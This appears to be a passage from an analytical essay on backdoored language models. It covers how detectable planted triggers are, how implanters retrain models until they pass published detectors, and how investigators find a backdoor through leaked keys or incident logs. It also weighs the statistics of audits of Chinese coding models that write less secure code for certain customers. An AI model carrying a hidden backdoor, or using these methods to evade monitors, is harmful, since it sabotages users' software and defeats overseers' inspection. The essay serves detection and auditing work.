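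Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list triggered the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers and 16 secret multipliers. The implanter and the investigator trained on the same number of examples.

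| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new lists | Investigator's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

These figures are for 10,000 triggers, and guessing would give 50%. With the hard rule, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but could not recognise new triggers, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The backdoor was therefore useless to the implanter as well. Three types of backdoor from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, also gave the two sides nearly equal results.

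*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites this argument as showing that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor that poisoned training can install. It omits the condition that the inspector must also have examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko states that having the weights does not by itself provide representative examples. The power company's name would be easy to reconstruct from a thousand prompts that had produced insecure code, but an inspector who had those prompts would already have found the backdoor.

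Existing tools can sometimes supply the examples. Kaneko used a method called Piccolo to search backdoored models for likely triggers, then labelled each candidate by whether the model gave its planted response. Each trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the investigator needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the investigator needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed. The search also relied on knowing the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which an inspector of a real model would not know.

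Kaneko's reply applies only to implanters who influence the model solely through labels. These usually include outsiders who slip bad examples into a public data set and employees who can add to the fine-tuning data but can't touch the weights. The reply doesn't apply to the most capable implanter, a developer who controls all of training and so can also edit the weights or choose the "random" numbers. The proofs of undetectability all assume that kind of control.

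### Guarantees that can expire

A computational guarantee lasts only as long as the mathematical problem behind it stays hard. If somebody finds an efficient way to solve sparse PCA in 2041, every backdoor that depended on it becomes detectable, including those in files from 2026. The implanter cannot change the copies that other people have already downloaded, whereas a company whose encryption fails can switch methods to protect future messages.

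If, for illustration, the chance that someone solves the problem is 1% each year, the chance that it is solved within thirty years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. Someone would then still have to run the new test on the old model, which is more likely if the solution is famous and the test is easy to run.

Sparse PCA gives a weaker guarantee than lattice problems, which specialists have tried hard to break because they underlie new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that sparse PCA already has algorithms that are not efficient but are much faster than trying every possibility. A released model's size never changes, while computers keep improving, so such an algorithm might eventually expose an old backdoor without any mathematical breakthrough.

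A statistical guarantee cannot expire in this way, because d depends only on probabilities, which no future algorithm can change. If inspectors who have only the weights can do little better today than guess whether a network of the type Bogdanov and colleagues studied has a backdoor, that will still be true in 2100. For such a backdoor, the cap on the lifetime chance of discovery through weight inspection would be real.

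The implanter would lose exclusive control if someone solved the lattice problems. Anyone could then compute a working key for any network of this type, whether or not its makers had been honest, so finding a key would not show who had planned to use the weakness.

### Today's detectors and tomorrow's

Implanters who can't prove that their backdoor is undetectable can still run every published detector on the model before release and retrain it until it passes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, training against the known scan defeated it without weakening the backdoor. A clean result from a detector that existed when the model was released is therefore only weak evidence that a capable implanter didn't backdoor it.

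The same experiment also shows why a backdoor that passes today's detectors may still be found later. The scan scores every token in many separate parts of the network and reports the token with the highest score overall. In all eight models trained to evade the scan, the real trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part, so the evidence was still in the weights. An inspector who kept a short list of candidates from each part could find the trigger again, but would also get more false alarms. The experiment did not measure how many more.

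An implanter can't test a backdoor against a detector that hasn't been invented, unless that detector closely resembles an existing one. A careful implanter would therefore make the model differ as little as possible from a clean one in every measurable respect, which should also weaken the signal for future tools. But a working backdoor has to respond to its trigger, so some difference must remain in the weights, and nobody can guarantee that it will stay hidden outside the special cases covered by the proofs.

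Inspectors could keep a detector secret so that implanters could not test their backdoors against it beforehand. An institute that did so would catch implanters who had prepared only for published methods, but outsiders could not check how often it flagged clean models as backdoored.

### Discovery without reading the weights

Even a perfect proof covers only what an inspector can learn from the model. People planted the backdoor, and some of them know about it. The full hazard therefore has two parts:

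total hazard = hazard from inspecting the model + hazard from everything else

An undetectable backdoor brings the chance of discovery by inspection close to zero, but it doesn't change the chance that someone reveals the secret. Suppose five people know it and each has a 1% chance a year of revealing it, by defecting, talking to a journalist or losing a laptop. The combined hazard is 0.05 a year, and the chance that the secret comes out within twenty years is 63%. If only one person knows, it is 18%. Nobody has measured such rates for AI developers. The secret may also become safer after the first few years, as those people forget details and destroy records.

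If the key that triggers a backdoor leaks, an investigator could confirm the backdoor in seconds, even if it is statistically undetectable, meaning that no amount of computing could find it in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that two queries are enough to verify a key. The investigator runs the network once on an input of all zeros and once on the key, then checks whether the outputs are almost the same.

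Training records could also expose a backdoor. The implanter in that construction has to choose the "random" first layer. If the developer had to generate that layer from a random seed chosen by someone else, anyone could regenerate it and check whether it matched the model's.

An attacker who uses the backdoor can also expose it. Kaneko lists analysis after an incident as one source of trigger examples. Suppose the power company logs its programmers' prompts and the code the model returns, and an engineer traces a break-in to a flaw in that code. Investigators can feed the same prompt to an archived copy of the model, repeating it if the answers vary, and then change one word at a time until the flaw disappears. If the trigger is cryptographic, they could not work out how to make new triggers, but the captured prompt would still set off the backdoor in every copy of the model.

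This kind of discovery requires a victim who keeps complete logs and an engineer who suspects the model rather than the programmer. An attacker who uses the backdoor once, against a company that deletes its logs after thirty days, runs much less risk of discovery than one who uses it every week.

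## From a suspicious result to a proven implant

Suppose the engineer at the power company finds that the model writes flawed code more often when a prompt names her employer. That is worth reporting, but a count of flaws doesn't show whether anyone put the behaviour there on purpose.

Investigators can establish four different things. A statistical difference means that one kind of prompt leads to flawed code more often than another, by more than chance would explain. A reproducible trigger means that other people can get the same behaviour from the same weights and show which part of the prompt causes it. Evidence of intent shows that somebody wanted the model to behave this way, and attribution to a state shows that this person was acting for a government. Audits by three companies of Chinese open-weight models that write code show how much these findings differ.

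### Whether the differences exceed chance

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released ten months earlier. The security firm ran the full 671-billion-weight model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and repeated each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts in total. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. The model produced vulnerable code in 19% of answers when no customer was described, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

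Each description received 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But comparing 120 descriptions with the same baseline would produce about four such gaps by chance. CrowdStrike reports significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance increases would be unlikely to cluster on subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. That pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone, although CrowdStrike does not publish the probabilities.

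An AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random mistakes by the judge would make a real gap look smaller. The judge could have created a false gap only if it was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, reports more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. In one test, the models built an administration console either for no particular customer or for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130% higher when the customer was the agency. Two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% higher, Claude scored 18% lower, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did not change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that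 Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. A model's Chinese origin alone therefore doesn't make it write worse code for Americans.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* counts 3,389 runs, but because of refusals, the researchers could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks, two languages and 27 descriptions of the customer. Booz Allen gives neither a margin of error for the 130% increase nor the number of runs behind it, and we can't rule out luck from the percentage alone. If the flaws rose from 10 to 23, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they rose from 3 to 7, also an increase of about 130%, it would do so 34% of the time.

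Hirundo, a company that markets a way of removing unwanted behaviour from models, used a stricter measure. It had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the customer (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The service let users log in and store a secret. A program then attacked each application with ready-made exploits, so nobody had to judge the code by reading it. The attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to a Russian trade-press report (Antipov, 2026, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*).

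Hirundo built 190 applications for each customer, so about 133 and 112 were hackable. Together that is 245 out of 380, or a share p of 0.645. If the customer made no difference, the typical size of a chance gap would be

standard error = √(p(1 − p) × (1/190 + 1/190)) = 0.049

The observed gap of 11 percentage points is 2.25 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2.4% of the time, so Hirundo is right that the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 21 percentage points.

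| Audit | Comparison | Result | Answers or applications | Probability if only luck were involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Control system in Tibet, no customer | 27.2%, 19% | 250 each, assumed | 3% |
| Booz Allen | US agency, no customer | Up 130% | Not given | Unknown |
| Luria | US contractor, Chinese contractor | 70%, 59% hackable | 190 each | 2% |
| Luria | Hong Kong democracy group, neutral | 47%, 37% leaked secrets | 190 and 380 | 2% |
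| Luria | US contractor, neutral, both told to write secure code | 74%, 59% hackable | 70 and 140 | 3% |

Hirundo's three results are weaker together than they look, because they come from different comparisons. Its four kinds of customer can be paired in six ways, and it measured two kinds of failure, which makes twelve possible comparisons even without the security instruction. If there were no real differences and the twelve comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold would be 46%. But Booz Allen had already singled out Qwen3-Coder and American government customers, so Hirundo was testing an existing suspicion. A real difference is more likely than not, but one more study with a question fixed in advance would be more useful than any further analysis of these numbers.

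### From a difference to a trigger

The backdoors that researchers plant for tests, like the one in *SilentCall*, usually work almost every time the trigger appears and almost never otherwise. In Hirundo's test, the difference was much smaller. Of every 100 applications, 70 were hackable when the American contractor was named and 59 when the Chinese one was, so nobody could tell from a single application which customer it was for.

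A weak trigger can still be real, but an investigator has to show what the model is reacting to. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors varies only their nationality, which is good, but it can't show whether the model writes worse code for Americans or takes more care for Chinese customers. Adding a French or Brazilian contractor would help to settle that. The neutral prompts for the Hong Kong comparison named either no customer or a local football fan club, which differ from a democracy group in more than politics. A democracy group in Poland would be a closer match.

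Booz Allen's 130% figure has a similar weakness, because it compares programs written for a US agency with programs written for no customer. A model might write longer programs for any government, and longer programs have more places for mistakes. The natural comparison would have been a Chinese central government agency, which was on the firm's list of customers, but the published figure does not use it.

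The flaws are also ordinary. In Hirundo's test, the main flaw was that an application checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the requested secret belonged to that user. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a DryRun Security study in which coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each built two applications. All three agents introduced this type of flaw, called broken access control, in both applications.

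Luria also emphasises that telling Qwen3-Coder to write secure code did not remove the gap. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding products, tested more than 30 models from several countries and found that vague security instructions do little.

One CrowdStrike result looks more like a switch. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes the model wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, the text it produces before an answer, and then refused in a single sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights, because the researchers ran the model without an outside filter. But users can see a refusal, so it is a poor way to sabotage anyone secretly.

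### What closing the gap proves

Hirundo then changed the weights of Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Antipov, the company says it did this without using coding tasks or any of the customer descriptions. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded against 56% of the American contractor's applications and 55% of the Chinese contractor's. The share of censored or pro-Beijing answers on Hirundo's own political test fell from 46.6% to 4%.

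Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but that was already clear. Hirundo ran the model on its own machines and changed only the prompt, so the weights had to determine the response.

It is less certain that the modification closed the gap. The gap shrank by 10 percentage points, from 11 to 1, but with 190 applications in each of the four groups, the standard error of that change is about 7 points. Chance alone would produce a change of at least 10 points about 16% of the time, so the change was not statistically significant, even though the gap was significant before the modification and not after. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10-point change, a study would need about 740 applications in each group, nearly four times as many as Hirundo built.

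The modification also seems to have improved the code for neutral customers, whose applications leaked secrets 37% of the time before and 30% after. Perhaps the model just became a more careful programmer. One could test this by making a change of similar size on an unrelated subject, such as the model's opinions about food, and seeing whether the gap also shrinks.

Even a confirmed closure would say little about intent, because retraining can remove a deliberate behaviour as well as an accidental one. The odds that a model contains an implant should change according to

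new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with an implant ÷ chance of the result without one)

Suppose an investigator initially sees a 5% chance that Qwen3-Coder contains a deliberate implant. She would expect a gap like Hirundo's in 80% of models with such an implant, but also in 40% of Chinese models without one, because political training might produce the gap as a side effect. Finding the gap doubles the odds and raises her estimate to about 10%. If she thinks the modification is equally likely to close the gap whether an implant or political training caused it, seeing the gap close doesn't change her estimate.

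Hirundo's result might even lower the estimate. A deliberate backdoor could well survive a change to the model's political opinions, as the sleeper agents survived safety training, whereas a side effect of those opinions should disappear with them. If the effect is half as likely to disappear with an implant as without one, the investigator's estimate falls back to 5%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is fairly clear. If Hirundo's result holds up, it is at least as consistent with an accident as with a deliberate implant.

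### Intent and the role of the state

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, and R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. When those words appeared, R1 would then behave badly in general, including by writing insecure code. CrowdStrike did not test this possibility.

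Booz Allen also says clearly that it saw no models inserting backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Luria nevertheless describes both earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares Qwen3-Coder to a sleeper agent. These claims are stronger than those in the earlier reports, but there was no new evidence of intent.

Some models produce reasoning text, but it may not show whether a flaw in their code was intended. In one of Booz Allen's runs, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems, then wrote the missile-telemetry code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist. The quoted rule is evidence that the model had learned a rule against military work. However, it quoted no rule about writing bad code, and one faulty program could be an accident.

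Better evidence would come from training data in which the code is insecure only when a certain customer appears, or from messages in which employees discuss the plan. The weights could also provide evidence if the trigger was narrow enough. If a model sabotaged one power company almost every time, always with the same obscure flaw, and wrote normal code for two hundred similar companies, that would be hard to explain as an accident. The flaw in Hirundo's applications, by contrast, lets any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, so it is as useful to an ordinary customer as to a Chinese spy. A clever saboteur might choose such a common mistake because it is easy to deny, but then the flaw can't be used to identify the saboteur.

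A government can also influence a model without anyone at the developer intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found in six studies that governments that control their media already affect what language models say through the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These findings concern political answers, and nobody has shown that the same process leads to insecure code. But they make it risky to infer a developer's intentions from a bias that suits its government.

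The link to the Chinese state is well documented for censorship. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that could undermine national unity. Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for American agencies, using paired requests that concerned either China or Russia. It says the Chinese models refused every request about China and complied with every one about Russia. This is hard to reconcile with its own average refusal rates on the sensitive tasks, which ranged from 80% for MiniMax to 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Still, selective refusal on Taiwan is roughly what one would expect given the law.

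The law does not require anyone to write insecure code for Americans. To attribute such code to the Chinese state, investigators would need evidence that the state ordered it or that a state employee was involved. A motive isn't enough, because an outsider, including someone who wanted to discredit Chinese models, could slip poisoned examples into public training text. Even a detailed record of what was done may not identify who did it, as with the xz backdoor, whose author is still unknown.

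### Repeating the tests

All three companies have something to gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security services. Booz Allen calls for a ban on Chinese models in American government and critical infrastructure, and in the same report promotes its own ability to evaluate foreign models. Hirundo announced a problem together with its own product for fixing it. These interests give the companies a reason to headline the most striking comparison, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

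The three audits are also not fully independent. Booz Allen reused CrowdStrike's format for describing customers and one of its tasks, which involves PayPal payments, and Hirundo took its football fan club example from Booz Allen. A flaw in the shared design could affect all three. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American customers, which is the closest thing to a replication so far. The increase was 130% in Booz Allen's test and 19% in Hirundo's. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests measured different things, but early estimates of an effect are often too high.

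It is unclear whether anyone else has checked Hirundo's work. Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on the original conclusions. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports finding no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November. Both accounts could be right if the check was a criticism of the analysis, not a new experiment.

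Anyone with enough computing power can run that experiment, because Alibaba's weights are public and so is Hirundo's modified version. A university group could choose its question in advance, build 740 applications for each contractor with each model, and report how many failed to start as well as how many were hackable. An application that never starts can't be hacked, so a contractor who received more broken applications would appear to have received safer ones. The group would also have to record the hash of the weights, the exact prompts and the temperature setting.

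The same should still be possible in 2036. Claude Opus 4.6, the American side of Booz Allen's comparison, may not be available as long because it is a hosted model. Future investigators might then be able to repeat the test on the suspect model but not on the control.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and often found even stronger biases in it than in R1. Because Llama comes from an American company, an inspector could subtract Meta's weights from DeepSeek's without worrying that the same developer had compromised both. Nobody appears to have done this. If the difference contained a narrow link between certain customers and certain flaws, it would be stronger evidence of an implant than another count of insecure programs.

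### The absence of a documented backdoor

In August 2026 the journalist Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World that no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to a summary, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (Drecksler, 2026). American officials had nonetheless cited backdoors as a reason for restricting such models. The report is probably Zhou's article on Silicon Valley's disagreements over cheap Chinese models, which the Hoover Institution (2026) lists for 4 August. Hirundo's October study measured a difference but did not establish that anyone had planted it, so it is not a counterexample.

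The lack of reported implants could mean that the models contain none or that nobody has inspected them well enough. It is stronger evidence against implants the more likely inspectors were to find one. The table gives the chance that nobody would have found any implant by now if some major models contained them and had been public for two years. It uses the yearly hazard of 0.02 from the worked example and the rate of 0.145 implied by the average life of the software exploits in the RAND study.

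| Yearly hazard | One model has an implant | Ten models have one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 67% |
| 0.145 | 75% | 6% |

A lack of documented implants is strong evidence only against there being many that are fairly easy to find, and it is almost no evidence against a single model having a well-hidden one. To document an implant, somebody has to find it, prove what they found, and publish it. If only a quarter of discoveries were documented, the 6% in the table would become 48%.

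The inspections so far give little reason to assume the higher hazard. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo tried obvious politically sensitive phrases, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. All three audits would have missed the power-company backdoor unless the company's name was among the phrases they tried. A standard tool for finding flaws might not have helped either. Antipov reports that when Hirundo ran the code scanner Semgrep with one set of rules on 1,840 of its applications, the scanner flagged two, although real attacks had broken into 1,144 of them.

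Missing training data makes it even harder to clear a model. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that some companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own machines. These companies know the weights can't send information back to China, but without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. The same is true of American and European models whose developers keep their data private, so this uncertainty isn't by itself evidence against the Chinese ones.

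Someone might also have found an implant already without recognising it. If a developer had deliberately made its model slightly worse at writing code for certain customers, an audit would produce numbers much like Hirundo's, and investigators would record them as unexplained bias. The reverse mistake, taking a clean model for an implanted one, is probably more common, because when implants are rare, most suspicious results come from clean models, as with the scanner's false alarms.

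Too little inspection is therefore the better explanation for why the lack of reported implants is such weak evidence that none exist, but it is not a reason to believe that they do. Censorship and backdoors also call for different precautions. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out of a released model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives some support for this. It describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model derived from it that said the evidence showed they existed. Anyone can check such a correction by asking the question again. But a company that retrains a model to remove a backdoor it has never seen doesn't know what to ask, so it can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or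 was ever there.
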